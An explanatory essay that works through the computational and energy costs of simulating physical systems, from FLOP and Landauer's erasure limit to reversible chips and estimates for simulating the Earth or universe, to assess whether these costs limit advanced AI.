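# The computational cost of simulating physical reality, and whether energy limits advanced AI

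## The question and the quantities that decide it

Simulating a physical system means calculating what it will do from rules that describe it. Weather services simulate the atmosphere several times a day, engineers simulate aircraft before building them, and chemists simulate molecules that nobody has yet made. These simulations take computer time and electricity, and the amounts rise steeply with the size of the system and the level of detail. Artificial intelligence (AI) uses the same two resources. People have made two arguments, based on these requirements, that there is a limit to how capable AI can become.

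The simulation argument is that a machine could know every law of physics that matters in daily life and still be unable to work out what those laws imply for a particular protein or engine, because the calculation would take longer than anyone could wait. It would have to try things out in the world, slowly, and it would make mistakes. The energy argument is that machines much more capable than people would need enormous amounts of computing, and therefore electricity, and there will not be enough chips and power stations to supply them.

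The simulation argument comes up mostly in disputes about whether a superintelligence, a hypothetical AI that exceeds the best humans in nearly all cognitive work, could design new technology by calculation alone. The usual example is the nanobot, a machine built on the scale of molecules. *Making Nanobots isn’t a one-shot process, even for an artificial superintelligence* argues that calculation would not be enough, because an AI may need much less data than people do but still needs some, and a new kind of nanobot requires new experiments. *Won’t AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, a page on the website for Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book on the dangers of superintelligence, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, acknowledges that even very fast thinkers must sometimes wait for results. But it argues that thought can replace many experiments, because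 a good enough reasoner can find the answer in old observations or replace a slow test with a quick one. *Yudkowsky + Wolfram on AI Risk [Machine Learning Street Talk]* (2024) outlines a four-hour conversation between Yudkowsky and the physicist Stephen Wolfram, which repeatedly returned to computational irreducibility, Wolfram's idea that some processes have no shortcut. *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026), from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, argues that people have thought hard about how good AIs might be but very little about how hard each technology is to develop.

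The argument that energy limits advanced AI is older than the current boom. *Energetics of the brain and AI* (2016) quotes an earlier estimate that a computer to match the human mind would draw more than 10 terawatts (10 trillion watts), within a factor of two of humanity's total power use at the time. Stiefel and Coggan (2023), in *The energy challenges of artificial superintelligence*, estimated that a superintelligence would need far more energy than an industrial nation can supply. Forecasters of AI growth face a more practical version of the argument. Arshad (2026), in *A ‘mismatch in timing’*, reported that data centres' demand for power was growing by 19% a year and the grid by 2%.

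### Operations, energy and time

Computing work is measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP. One FLOP is a single arithmetic operation on numbers with a fractional part, such as multiplying 2.5 by 1.3. FLOP/s is the number of these operations per second. Ostrovsky (2026), in *What you need to know about AI energy use*, estimates that a chatbot's reply takes roughly 10^14 FLOP and that training a leading model takes about 10^26. If everyone on Earth did one operation per second, the training would take about 400 million years. Training takes about a trillion times as many operations as a reply, a difference of twelve orders of magnitude (factors of ten).

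Energy is measured in joules. Power is the rate at which energy is used, and is measured in watts. One watt is one joule per second, so a 10-watt bulb uses 10 × 300 = 3,000 joules in five minutes. Ostrovsky estimates that a free chatbot uses 0.6 watt-hours, or 2,160 joules, to reply to a 100-word prompt, which is less than the bulb uses in those five minutes. An American household uses about 29,000 watt-hours a day, or about 1,200 watts on average. When a news story describes a data centre in gigawatts (billions of watts), it gives the rate at which the building uses energy, not how much energy any one computation needs.

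For that there is a simple product:

energy = number of operations × joules per operation

According to Stiefel and Coggan, the American supercomputer Frontier draws 21 million watts to perform 1.685 × 10^18 FLOP/s. That is about 1.2 × 10^-11 joules per FLOP, or 80 billion FLOP per joule. At that efficiency, a job of 10^26 FLOP would use about 1.2 × 10^15 joules, or roughly 350 gigawatt-hours.

The second factor in the product, the energy per operation, varies a great deal. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025) puts the efficiency achievable with today's chips at 10^13 FLOP per joule, at which the same job would use less than 3 gigawatt-hours. Part of the gap comes from precision, because AI chips mostly work with low-precision numbers, while Frontier's rating is for high-precision ones. Another part comes from which energy uses are counted.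 Ostrovsky notes that less than half of the power in an AI data centre reaches the chips, and much of the rest goes to cooling. His figures for the chatbot's reply imply about 2 × 10^-11 joules per FLOP, which is less efficient than Frontier, because they include a share of the energy used to develop the model. An energy estimate that doesn't specify the precision and the energy uses it counts can easily be off by a factor of a hundred.

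According to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*, the energy efficiency of AI hardware has improved by roughly 40% a year, while the power needed to train leading models has doubled annually. Together, these trends multiply the FLOP/s used for training by about 1.4 × 2 = 2.8 each year.

Time has two lower bounds, and a computation has to respect both:

time ≥ total operations ÷ operations per second

time ≥ number of steps that must come one after another × time per step

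Frontier would need nearly two years at its full rate to perform 10^26 FLOP. Ten Frontiers would need about ten weeks if the work divided evenly among them, and would use the same total energy at ten times the power. Extra machines do not change the second bound, because a simulation that moves forward in time has to finish one step before it can start the next. If it has 10^15 steps and each takes a billionth of a second, it runs for a million seconds, or eleven and a half days, however many machines are available.

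If Anyone Builds It illustrates the point with a three-hour shopping trip, two hours of which are spent riding a horse to and from the store. A car ten times as fast as the horse cuts the travel to 12 minutes, but the whole trip still takes 72 minutes, so it is only two and a half times faster. No car can bring the trip under an hour, because the shopping itself takes that long.

The same bound can also favour the machine. If Anyone Builds It's *How smart could a superintelligence get?* points out that transistors switch billions of times a second, while even the fastest neurons fire only about a hundred times. Even if it took 1,000 switchings in a row to do the work of one neural spike, the machine would still think 10,000 times faster than a person. This estimate covers only the signal that a spike carries, not the work of deciding whether the neuron fires. The page says there is no known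 agreed figure for that work, but that it would be surprising if it needed a chain much longer than a thousand switchings.

### How cost grows with size and detail

N is the size of a problem, such as the number of atoms in a crystal or towns on a delivery route. The amount of computation needed is polynomial if it grows as a fixed power of N, such as N cubed, and exponential if each additional atom or town multiplies it by a fixed factor, such as two. The difference is hardly noticeable when N is small.

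| N | Cost if it grows as N³ | Cost if it grows as 2^N |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 1,000 | 1,024 |
| 20 | 8,000 | about 1 million |
| 100 | 1 million | about 1.3 × 10^30 |

If each unit of cost is one FLOP, Frontier finishes the cubic calculation for N = 100 in less than a trillionth of a second and the exponential one in about 24,000 years. A machine a thousand times faster could handle a system ten times as large in the same time if the cost is cubic, but only ten more atoms if it is exponential.

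A calculation that scales polynomially can still take a long time. A cubic calculation that takes one minute for 100 electrons takes almost 17 hours for 1,000 and nearly two years for 10,000. Whether a problem is solvable in practice depends on the exponent of N, the size the user needs, and how much computation the smallest case takes.

"Exponential" also describes quantities that grow by a fixed percentage each year. Demand that grows by 19% a year doubles in about four years, and a grid that grows by 2% a year doubles in 35. Such forecasts are much more sensitive to the growth rate than to the starting point. *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth* (2026) starts with AI using 1.5% of the world's electricity in 2024 and growing lately at about 15% a year, and projects that it will match all other consumption by about 2050. The starting figure looks too high, because Forethought puts the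 share of all data centres at 1 to 1.5%, with AI using only 10 to 20% of that. But starting five or ten times lower, at the same growth rate, would delay the date by only ten to twenty years. Whether anything can keep growing at 15% a year for that long matters much more.

The remaining quantity is fidelity, which is how closely a simulation matches the real process in the quantities its user cares about. For a steel ball the size of a plum dropped from 20 metres, the school formula that ignores air gives a fall of 2.02 seconds, which is right to within one per cent. The same formula is useless for a feather. It also has no fidelity for a user who wants to know what sound the steel ball makes when it lands.

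Higher-fidelity simulations usually take more computation, and the increase is often easy to work out. A typical simulation of air or water divides space into small cubes and time into short steps. Halving the width of the cubes gives eight times as many cubes, and the time steps generally have to be halved too, so the simulation takes sixteen times as much computation. Making the cubes ten times narrower takes 10,000 times as much.

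People who disagree about how much computation a simulation needs are therefore often talking about different simulations. For example, *If Anyone Builds It* compares neurons with transistors. It says that a model in which each neuron is simply on or off is probably too crude to do a brain's work, and allows for hundreds of transistors per neuron to represent spikes of different strengths. It makes no claim about the computation needed to reproduce a neuron's neurotransmitters or atoms, because the goal is to match the brain's thinking. Someone who wants to predict how a drug will act on that neuron also has to simulate its chemistry, and so would arrive at a different estimate.

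### Three meanings of "limit"

Both arguments are that something limits AI, and "limits" can mean three things. A ceiling bounds what anyone can do, however much equipment they have. A cap bounds how much they can do at once with the equipment they have. A brake bounds how fast the equipment, or whatever else they depend on, can grow.

Suppose a bakery has four ovens that hold 25 loaves each, and a loaf takes forty minutes to bake. A customer who wants raw dough turned into bread within ten minutes has hit a ceiling, because more ovens would not help and a hotter one would burn the crust. A customer who wants 300 loaves in the next forty minutes has hit the cap, because each loaf is possible but only 100 fit. A hotel that wants 300 loaves baked at the same time every morning, starting next spring, has hit a brake. The baker has the money and floor space for the eight extra ovens, but the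 manufacturer delivers one every six months, so the hotel will get its bread four years from now.

The simulation argument can take any of these forms. If the computation needed for an exact result grows exponentially with N, there is in effect a ceiling beyond a fairly small N. If a good approximation exists but needs more machines than anyone has today, the obstacle is a cap. If calculation falls short and a designer has to run experiments, the experiments are a brake, which slows the work but may not prevent it.

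The energy argument also involves both ceilings and caps. Forethought's note is about ceilings, meaning how far AI could improve before reaching physical limits. According to the note, progress could slow long before then for other reasons. Caps depend on what has already been built. Tom's Hardware's *AI data center power demand will double by 2030*, reporting on the *World Energy Outlook 2026* of the International Energy Agency (IEA), puts the capacity of all the world's data centres at 120 gigawatts. A cap can also apply to a single site. Ostrovsky writes that the largest American power plant can generate around 7 gigawatts and that training a leading model could require 10 by the end of the decade, though a company could get round this by connecting several sites with fibre-optic cable.

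Most of the factors the IEA describes slow the growth of data centres. New power lines and transformers take years to arrive, and the IEA's *Key questions on energy and AI* (2026) charts the lead times for these and other bottlenecks on a scale of two to six years. Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (2026) describes shortages of memory chips, chip packaging and power equipment as a "speed limit" on the industry. The IEA still expects data centres' electricity use to roughly double between 2025 and 2030. Its *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* says these bottlenecks make the most aggressive near-term scenarios less likely, but investment in clearing them could push demand after 2030 above the central projection.

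## The least energy a computation can use

Computers have come to use far less energy per operation. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) reports that the number of operations per joule doubled every 1.5 years between 1946 and 2000, and every 2.7 years after that. Energy could still limit computing despite this trend, because physics sets a minimum on the energy needed for one step, erasing information.

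### Why erasing a bit releases heat

A bit is a piece of information with two possible values, 0 and 1. In 1961 Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, showed that a computer has to give off some heat whenever it erases one. Physicists call the minimum the Landauer limit:

heat released per erased bit ≥ k T ln 2

T is the temperature of the surroundings in kelvins, which count up from absolute zero. Boltzmann's constant, k, converts temperature into energy and equals 1.38 × 10^-23 joules per kelvin. The natural logarithm of 2, written ln 2, is about 0.693.

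*Information and Entropy in Quantum Theory* derives the limit from a gas that consists of a single atom. Imagine the atom in a box with a removable partition down the middle. An atom on the left stands for 0 and an atom on the right for 1. Erasing the bit means making it 0 whatever it was before, which takes three steps:

1. Pull out the partition. The atom can now be anywhere in the box. This takes no work.
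2. Slowly push a piston in from the right until the atom has only the left half. A gas of one atom in a volume V has a pressure of kT/V, so the resistance grows as the space shrinks. Adding up pressure times change in volume, from the full box to half of it, gives kT ln 2 of work.
3. Put the partition back and withdraw the piston. The atom is on the left, so the bit is 0.

The surroundings hold the atom at temperature T throughout, so it ends with the same energy it started with. All the work has therefore gone into the surroundings as heat.

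Someone who knew the atom was on the right could move it to the left without releasing heat, by turning the box around. But the same turn would move an atom on the left to the right. A single procedure that leaves the atom on the left, whichever side it started on, has to release heat.

The result does not depend on boxes and pistons. As the physicist Seth Lloyd explains in *Ultimate physical limits to computation*, the laws of motion never turn two different states of the world into the same state. If a bit ends up as 0 whether it began as 0 or as 1, some trace of the old value must remain elsewhere. If that trace is in another part of the memory, the computer has only moved the bit. Otherwise, the trace is in the random motion of molecules, which is heat. *Deriving Landauer's erasure principle from statistical mechanics* reaches the same limit from general postulates, without assuming any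 particular device.

At 300 K (27°C) the limit is about 2.9 × 10^-21 joules. At 2.7 K, the temperature of the radiation that fills empty space, it is about 2.6 × 10^-23 joules, or 110 times less. Cooling a computer on Earth to 2.7 K wouldn't save energy overall, because even an ideal refrigerator needs about 110 joules of work to pump one joule of heat from 2.7 K up to 300 K. This brings the total back to the room-temperature limit. *Remarkably close to the minimum permitted by physics* (Amir, 2026) describes a superconducting memory bit that works at -269°C and flips using an estimated five times the minimum energy. It reportedly uses a million times less energy than today's chips, not counting cooling. Cooling it with an ideal refrigerator would reduce that advantage to a factor of about 14,000, and real refrigerators would reduce it further.

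Reaching the limit of kT ln 2 also requires erasing information infinitely slowly, according to *The Thermodynamic Cost of Erasing Information in Finite-time* (2022). Faster erasure releases more heat, and even infinitely slow erasure reaches the limit only on average over many erasures.

Some physicists dispute the principle itself, and *Landauer Principle and Thermodynamics of Computation* (2025) reviews their objections. One is that engineers could in principle erase a bit in a thermodynamically reversible way. This is true of the box, because letting the atom slowly push the piston back out recovers the work, but it also scrambles the bit again. While the bit stays erased, the heat remains in the surroundings, and a data centre still has to supply that energy. Some researchers also claim that erasure can absorb heat when bits are entangled with their surroundings, a quantum form of correlation.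 Neither objection matters much for today's chips, which give off far more heat than the limit requires.

### How far above the limit current chips are

Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) puts Nvidia's widely used H100 AI chip at up to 1.4 × 10^12 FLOP per joule, and Meta's MTIA chip at up to 2.1 × 10^12. Both figures are for arithmetic on 16-bit numbers. At 40% a year, efficiency doubles about every two years, so the best chips of late 2026 would reach about 4 × 10^12 if the trend has held.

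The H100 thus uses about 7 × 10^-13 joules per FLOP, which is 250 million times the Landauer limit at room temperature. This ratio overstates how much more efficient chips in their present form can become, because it compares a whole arithmetic operation with the erasure of a single bit.

A chip multiplies two numbers by passing their bits through many small circuits called gates. An AND gate, for example, outputs 1 if both inputs are 1 and outputs 0 otherwise. Three different pairs of inputs give 0, and the chip keeps no record of which pair it received. Multiplying two 16-bit numbers to get one 16-bit result loses at least 16 bits if the chip discards the inputs. An ordinary circuit loses many more because it discards intermediate results at every gate.

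Ho and colleagues estimated how many transistors, the tiny switches that make up gates, change state in one operation. They started from a bare circuit for multiplying 4-bit whole numbers, which needs about 300 transistors. In a typical chip about a tenth of the transistors change state at any moment, which gives 30 changes per operation. Control circuits and other overhead could raise this to 3,000. A multiplier's size grows roughly with the square of the number of bits, so a 16-bit operation takes 16 times as many changes, or between about 500 and 50,000. If each change erases one bit, the H100 uses between 5,000 and 500,000 times the Landauer limit.

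The need for reliability further limits how far energy use can fall. A transistor that stored a bit with only kT ln 2 of energy would keep flipping by accident, because random thermal motion carries similar amounts of energy. Ho and colleagues put the least energy per switch for a reliable conventional transistor between 3 × 10^-20 and 10^-18 joules, or 10 to 350 times the kT ln 2 limit.

### The energy used to move data

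A chip uses electricity both to do arithmetic and to move numbers between memory and the circuits that use them. Moving numbers takes energy because the chip has to charge a wire to send a signal along it.

| Step | Energy in joules |
| --- | --- |
| Erasing one bit at 300 K (minimum) | 2.9 × 10^-21 |
| Arithmetic for one 16-bit FLOP | about 1.5 × 10^-13 |
| Sending one bit across a chip | 6 × 10^-13 |
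| Reading one bit from the main memory | about 5 × 10^-12 |
| Sending one bit to another chip | 10^-12 to 10^-11 |

Ho and colleagues collected these rough figures, except for the first row. Reading a 16-bit number from memory takes about 8 × 10^-11 joules, more than 500 times as much as the arithmetic for one operation. A chip that fetched its numbers from memory for every operation would use nearly all its energy on fetching, so programmers try to use each number many times each time it is fetched.

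The arithmetic in the table accounts for only about a fifth of the H100's 7 × 10^-13 joules per FLOP, a rough estimate because the two figures come from different sources. The rest goes to data movement, control circuits and other overhead. Ho and colleagues cite a 2004 finding that wires used about half of chips' switching power, and think the share has probably grown. Transistors need less energy as they shrink, but a centimetre of wire needs about as much as it did in 2007.

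Designers could lower the energy per centimetre by spacing the wires further apart, but the signals would have to travel further. Even light travels only 16 centimetres in one clock cycle of the H100.

### How much better conventional chips can get

Ho and colleagues combined these costs into an estimate of the best efficiency that conventional chips could ever reach:

energy per FLOP = (energy per switch × number of switches) + (charge-holding capacity per metre of wire × average wire length × number of wires × voltage²)

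Each quantity on the right was assigned a low and a high value. Voltage, for example, ranges from 0.1 to 0.6 volts, compared with about 0.7 today. Wire energy is proportional to the square of the voltage, so this range alone changes it by a factor of 36. The number of switches and wires is the largest unknown, with a high value 100 times the low one. A computer then drew random values from all the ranges many times and calculated the efficiency for each draw.

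The central estimate is 4.7 × 10^15 FLOP per joule for 4-bit numbers, or about 2.9 × 10^14 for 16-bit ones, which is roughly 200 times as efficient as the H100. The uncertainty is about a factor of five either way, so the remaining improvement could easily be as small as 40-fold or as large as 1,000-fold.

At 40% a year, a 200-fold improvement takes about 16 years, so counting from 2023, the trend would end around 2039. The factor of five moves that date by about five years either way. At the slower rate of one doubling every 2.7 years, the same improvement takes about 21 years.

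At the efficiency ceiling, the chips in a training run of 10^26 FLOP would use about 100 megawatt-hours, compared with 20,000 megawatt-hours at the H100's best efficiency. At ten cents per kilowatt-hour, the electricity would cost about $10,000 instead of $2 million.

More recent hardware suggests that chips can still become more efficient, though shrinking transistors may not achieve this quickly. *We Thought Computer Chips Were Running Out of Room* (Lee, 2026) reports that IBM has built a chip using a sub-1-nanometre process. The chip is up to 70% more energy-efficient than IBM's 2-nanometre chip from 2021, and products could follow within five years. A 70% gain over five years is only about 11% a year. If IBM's progress is typical, most of the gain would have to come from elsewhere for AI chips to keep improving by 40% a year, such as from circuits that do only the arithmetic AI needs.

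The 200-fold estimate is an upper limit for one technology. It leaves out chips that compute with light, chips that do arithmetic inside the memory, computers that avoid erasing information, and analog chips, which represent numbers as continuous quantities instead of bits.

### Computing without erasing

Some logical operations in a computer have no minimum heat because they erase nothing. Lloyd recounts that the mathematician John von Neumann wrongly speculated in the 1950s that every operation must release kT ln 2 of heat. A NOT gate, for example, turns 0 into 1 and 1 into 0, so the input can always be worked out from the output. Copying a bit into blank memory also has no minimum heat in principle, according to *The physics of forgetting*.

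A computer could therefore avoid the Landauer limit by never erasing information, but its memory would soon fill with intermediate results. Landauer thought this made the idea useless. Quanta Magazine's *How Can AI Researchers Save Energy?* (2025) describes how his colleague Charles Bennett solved this problem in 1973. The computer runs the calculation forward and keeps every intermediate result, copies the answer, and then runs the calculation backward until the working memory is blank again.

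Suppose a computer has to multiply 12 × 13 × 14. It first stores 12 × 13 = 156, then multiplies by 14 to get 2,184 and copies the result. It then runs the first multiplication in reverse, using the 12 and 13 it still has, to return the 156 to zero without the heat that simply wiping that memory would release. This step loses no information because the 156 was fully determined by the inputs.

Running the whole computation backward roughly doubles the time. Bennett and others later found ways to trade time against memory. *RENESIS* (2026), which presents software for converting ordinary circuit designs into reversible ones, lists the other drawbacks: extra lines to carry the additional bits, unwanted outputs, and the circuitry for running backward.

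*RENESIS* also explains why reversible logic could save much more energy than the Landauer limit suggests. An ordinary chip changes its voltages abruptly and turns the energy of each switch into heat. An adiabatic chip changes them gradually, so most of the charge can flow back to the power supply for reuse. The charge needs a conducting path out of the circuit, which exists only after the circuit has run its calculation backward. A circuit that erases a bit therefore loses the full energy of the switch, which in practice is thousands of times kT ln 2 or more.

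Gradual changes take longer, so a reversible computer gives off less heat when it runs more slowly. In 2022 Hannah Earley, then at the University of Cambridge, calculated precisely how the heat falls as the computer slows down. Von Hippel (2025), in *Vaire Computing aims to tame the AI energy crisis*, gives a practical rule that a reversible chip running at half speed draws a quarter of the power. Two chips at half speed therefore do the same work as one at full speed for half the power, and ten chips at a tenth of the speed do it for a tenth.

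This suits AI, because most of its calculations can be divided among many chips. It suits a simulation with a long chain of steps much less, since each step would take ten times as long. At recent prices it would not save money either. Ho and colleagues put the price of an H100 at $30,000 in 2023 and the electricity to run it for five years at about $3,000. If reversible chips cost the same, buying nine more of them would add $270,000 to save $2,700 on electricity.

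Reversible computers also make errors, and correcting an error means erasing the record of it. According to Lloyd, this releases at least kT ln 2 of energy for each wrong bit. A machine with one error per billion operations would have to release only a billionth of the Landauer limit per operation, so the physical minimum is still extremely low.

Reversible hardware is still at an early stage. Vaire Computing, a London company that Earley co-founded, has built a test chip called Ice River that combines reversible logic with an on-chip power supply that recycles energy. In an August 2025 test, it used about 30% less energy than a regular chip doing the same computation, according to Science News' *This experimental computer chip reuses energy*. The company had claimed a 50% saving from its initial tests that May, as Kahn (2025) reported in *Startup working on ‘reversible computing’ chip for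 AI*.

The difference may come from which part of the chip the company measured. Quantum Zeitgeist's *Vaire A British Startup Validates Reversible Computing* gives an energy-recovery factor of 1.77 for a bank of capacitors, which only store charge, and 1.41 for a circuit that adds numbers. If these factors compare a regular chip's energy use with Ice River's, the savings are 44% and 29%. In eeNews Europe's *Vaire tips reversible resonator circuit*, Earley said the company had deliberately kept the logic simple and put more effort into the part that recycles energy. An AI chip would need far more complicated logic. Erik DeBenedictis, who runs another computing company, told Science News that Vaire was much closer to a useful reversible chip than anyone before it, but still faced a challenge.

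### How energy limits speed

If a reversible computer can use almost no energy per operation by running slowly, the remaining question is how fast a computer can run with a given amount of energy. Margolus and Levitin, in *The maximum speed of dynamical evolution*, proved a limit that applies to any isolated physical system. Suppose a system has an average energy E above the lowest it could have. The number of times per second it can change into a clearly different state is at most

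2E / (π ħ)

where ħ, the reduced Planck constant, is 1.05 × 10^-34 joule-seconds. In quantum physics a system can be in a combination of states with different energies, and it changes as these drift out of step with one another. With more energy available, they can drift faster. Earlier physicists had found a limit based on the spread of these energies, but the spread can be as large as one likes even if the average is small, so it was not clear that a small amount of energy meant a low speed. Levitin and Toffoli (2009), in *The fundamental limit on the rate of quantum dynamics*, later combined the two limits into one.

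The formula gives the maximum rate for flipping back and forth between two states. A computer has to go through a long series of different states, and the maximum rate for that is half as high. One extra joule can therefore add at most about 3 × 10^33 operations per second.

The computer contains this joule of energy but doesn't have to use it up. Lloyd points out in *Computational capacity of the universe* that flipping a bit requires energy, but that this energy need not turn into heat. The limit is therefore not a maximum number of operations per joule of electricity.

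Lloyd applied the formula to a computer with a mass of one kilogram and a volume of one litre. By E = mc², its total energy is 9 × 10^16 joules, so it can perform at most 5.4 × 10^50 operations per second. Dividing the energy among more gates does not change this limit, because each gate slows down in proportion. He estimated that the computer could hold about 10^31 bits.

All of the machine's matter would have to turn into energy, and its memory would resemble a thermonuclear explosion at hundreds of millions of degrees. Even with only one error per ten billion operations, removing the errors would take about 4 × 10^26 watts, roughly the power output of the Sun. Lloyd concluded that a real machine would have to run more slowly.

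Lloyd also considered a kilogram of ordinary matter with one bit on each atomic nucleus, which could perform about 10^40 operations per second. The H100 performs about 10^15 FLOP per second. Even if each FLOP counts as 50,000 simple operations, this computer would be some 10^20 times faster. But if each of its operations erased a bit at room temperature, it would give off almost 3 × 10^19 watts of heat, over a million times the power humanity uses. A computer anywhere near that speed would have to be almost entirely reversible.

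## Simulating the Earth or the universe exactly

In 2001 Lloyd applied the Margolus-Levitin speed limit to the whole visible universe. He wanted to know how many operations all its matter could have performed since the big bang. His calculation amounts to multiplying three numbers, and it ignores errors of a factor of ten or so:

- the energy of all the matter within view, about 10^68 joules
- the most operations per second that one joule allows, about 10^34
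- the age of the universe, a few times 10^17 seconds

The product is about 10^120 operations.

Lloyd's limit on memory comes from entropy, which measures how many microscopic states a system could be in. An entropy of one Boltzmann constant, k, corresponds to about 1.4 bits. The matter in the universe would have the most entropy if it all turned into radiation, and it could then hold about 10^90 bits. Lloyd estimated that the total would rise to about 10^120 bits if gravity also stores information, but cautioned that an accurate figure needs a quantum theory of gravity, which nobody has yet. For comparison, he estimated that human-made computers had performed no more than 10^31 operations in the two years before his paper.

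These numbers are also the minimum a quantum computer would need to simulate the universe exactly. A quantum computer, whose bits can be in combinations of 0 and 1, can simulate any system whose parts affect only their neighbours. It needs as many bits as the system has, and a number of operations proportional to the time it simulates. Lloyd left open how much overhead this involves for the known particles, and whether it works for gravity. Even with no overhead, the computer would need all the matter in the universe and would take as long as the universe has taken. Neukart, Indset and colleagues (2022) add in *Constraints, observations, and experiments on the simulation hypothesis* that a computer smaller than the universe it simulates would eventually run out of resources, because an accurate simulation becomes more complex as entropy grows.

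This limit applies only to simulating the whole universe. A computer that simulates only the Earth could in principle be much bigger than the Earth.

### Vazza's three cases

Vazza (2025), in *Astrophysical constraints on the simulation hypothesis for this Universe*, estimated what such a computer would need. Vazza is an astrophysicist at the University of Bologna, and he was testing the simulation hypothesis, the idea that the world people experience is a computer program. His method has two steps. The first is to work out the most information that a region of space can hold:

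maximum bits = 2π E R / (ħ c ln 2)

E is the total energy in the region, including the mc² energy of its matter, R is the region's radius, and c is the speed of light. Physicists call this the Bekenstein bound and derive it from the thermodynamics of black holes. The second step is to multiply the number of bits by the Landauer limit at 2.7 K, the temperature of empty space. In the units Vazza uses, the limit is 2.6 × 10^-16 erg per bit (an erg is a ten-millionth of a joule).

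The Earth has an mc² energy of 5.5 × 10^48 erg and a radius of 6,370 kilometres, so the formula gives 9.8 × 10^74 bits. Erasing them all once takes 2.55 × 10^59 erg. This figure comes from Vazza's text and follows from his formula, although his summary table lists 3.0 × 10^59 erg.

| Simulation | Bits | Energy to erase every bit once | Comparison |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Visible universe in full detail | 3.5 × 10^124 | 8.9 × 10^108 erg | 3 × 10^30 times all the energy in the visible universe |
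| Earth in full detail | 9.8 × 10^74 | 2.6 × 10^59 erg | half the mc² energy of a cluster of 330,000 suns |
| Coarse Earth | 1.65 × 10^51 | 4.3 × 10^35 erg | the Sun's output in about two minutes |

Full detail here means detail down to the Planck length, 1.6 × 10^-33 centimetres. No experiment has come close to this scale, so Vazza also asked how coarse a simulated Earth could be before the people in it noticed. Particle colliders have examined much finer detail than everyday life requires, but only inside their tunnels. The most energetic cosmic rays probe even finer detail, but they stop in the atmosphere. The best seismic images of the Earth's deep interior resolve only about 100 kilometres, so a simulator might hope to simulate most of the planet coarsely.

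Vazza argues that neutrinos rule this out. These particles pass through the whole planet almost without touching anything, and the IceCube observatory at the South Pole detects a few of them after they have done so. The most energetic have a wavelength of about 1.2 × 10^-21 centimetres, which he takes as the coarsest resolution that would still fit the data. He then divides the number of bits by the number of Planck-length squares that fit in a square one neutrino wavelength wide, a scaling he chooses rather than derives. A grid of cubes one neutrino wavelength wide would have about 6 × 10^89 cells, far more than the number of bits the bound allows for the Earth in full detail.

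### Why the coarse Earth is too slow

Vazza's case against the coarse Earth is about speed, because an advanced civilisation could collect the energy it needs, which equals two minutes of sunlight. Light crosses one neutrino wavelength in 4.1 × 10^-32 seconds. If the simulation has to advance in steps this short, one simulated second takes about 2.4 × 10^31 steps, and every bit needs at least one operation per step.

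Vazza chose a black hole as the computer because Lloyd had argued that nothing else could perform more operations per second on each bit. A black hole just large enough to hold 1.65 × 10^51 bits would have a radius of about a nanometre and, depending on its working temperature, could perform between 8 × 10^15 and 5.6 × 10^17 operations per bit per second. At the higher rate, simulating one second would take 4.2 × 10^13 seconds, which is about 1.3 million years, not the 14 million Vazza gives. At the lower rate, it would take 3 × 10^15 seconds, or about 100 million years, which matches his figure.

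Dividing the work among more processors inside the black hole would not help, for the same reason as in Lloyd's one-kilogram computer. A heavier computer would have more energy, but it would also be larger, so its signals would have to travel further.

The length of the time step matters much more than the choice of computer. Vazza also tries a step of 10^-20 seconds, about the shortest time anyone has measured directly. By his formulas, one simulated second then takes between three minutes and three and a half hours (he gives 40 seconds as the lower figure). The million-year figure comes from updating every bit of the planet often enough to follow its fastest-changing particles. Programmers who simulate real systems often avoid this by using short steps only for the parts that need them, which could work here because high-energy neutrinos are rare.

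A slow simulation is also less of a problem for the simulation hypothesis than Vazza suggests. People inside a simulation could not notice that each of their seconds took a million years outside. Speed does matter if the simulation is used for prediction, because a forecast that arrives after the event is useless.

### The maximum and the actual amount of information

The Bekenstein bound gives the most information a region could hold. The Earth has about 1.3 × 10^50 atoms, so Vazza's figure for full detail allows more than 10^24 bits per atom. The actual entropy of hot rock and iron is several k per atom, or roughly ten bits. A quantum computer could therefore record the exact state of the Earth's atoms in about 10^51 bits, 10^24 times fewer than Vazza's full-detail figure. This happens to be close to Vazza's number for the coarse Earth.

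The gap is similar for the universe. *A New Census of the Universe's Entropy* (Profumo, Colombo-Murphy and colleagues, 2024) puts the maximum entropy at 3 × 10^122 k and the entropy of the radiation left over from the big bang at 5.2 × 10^89 k. Black holes contribute far more, and *Biocosmology* (2022) cites an estimate of 3 × 10^104 k for them. In bits, that is still about 10^20 times smaller than Vazza's figure. Undiscovered giant black holes could in theory hold up to 10^118 k, according to Profumo and colleagues, but even this is less than a ten-thousandth of the maximum. *A Larger Estimate of the Entropy of the Universe* (2009) points out that life depends on this gap, because a universe at maximum entropy could have no irreversible processes, such as stars burning or animals digesting food.

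Vazza acknowledges that describing the real state might take fewer bits than the bound. In earlier work he found that about 10^16 bits, a few thousand terabytes at most, are enough for a statistical description of how the cosmic web evolved. The cosmic web is the network of galaxies and gas that spans the universe. But he thinks an error-free simulation needs much more, and he finds it implausible that his totals could fall by several orders of magnitude. The entropy estimates suggest that they could fall by twenty orders of magnitude or more.

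### The cost of erasing

Vazza's energy figures also assume that the computer erases its memory. He says that after setting up the full-detail Earth, the computer would have to release roughly the same amount of energy again at every time step. A reversible computer would not have to do this. Vazza mentions reversible computing in a footnote, but argues that error correction and some logical operations, such as AND, unavoidably erase information. He is right about error correction, but Bennett's method can perform an AND operation without erasing information.

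For the coarse Earth, erasing every bit at every step would take about 10^67 erg per simulated second. A reversible computer that made one error per billion operations, and erased only the errors, would need a billionth of that, or 10^58 erg. This is still 3 × 10^24 times what the Sun emits in a second. Reversible computing therefore weakens Vazza's argument but does not defeat it with steps this short. Fewer steps would reduce both the energy and the time.

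### Simulating only what people notice

The philosopher Nick Bostrom started the modern debate in 2003 with *Are You Living in a Computer Simulation?* He argued that one of three things is very likely true: almost all civilisations die out before they can simulate their ancestors, almost none that can do so want to, or people like us are almost certainly living in such a simulation. His argument included an estimate of the computation needed to simulate all of human history.

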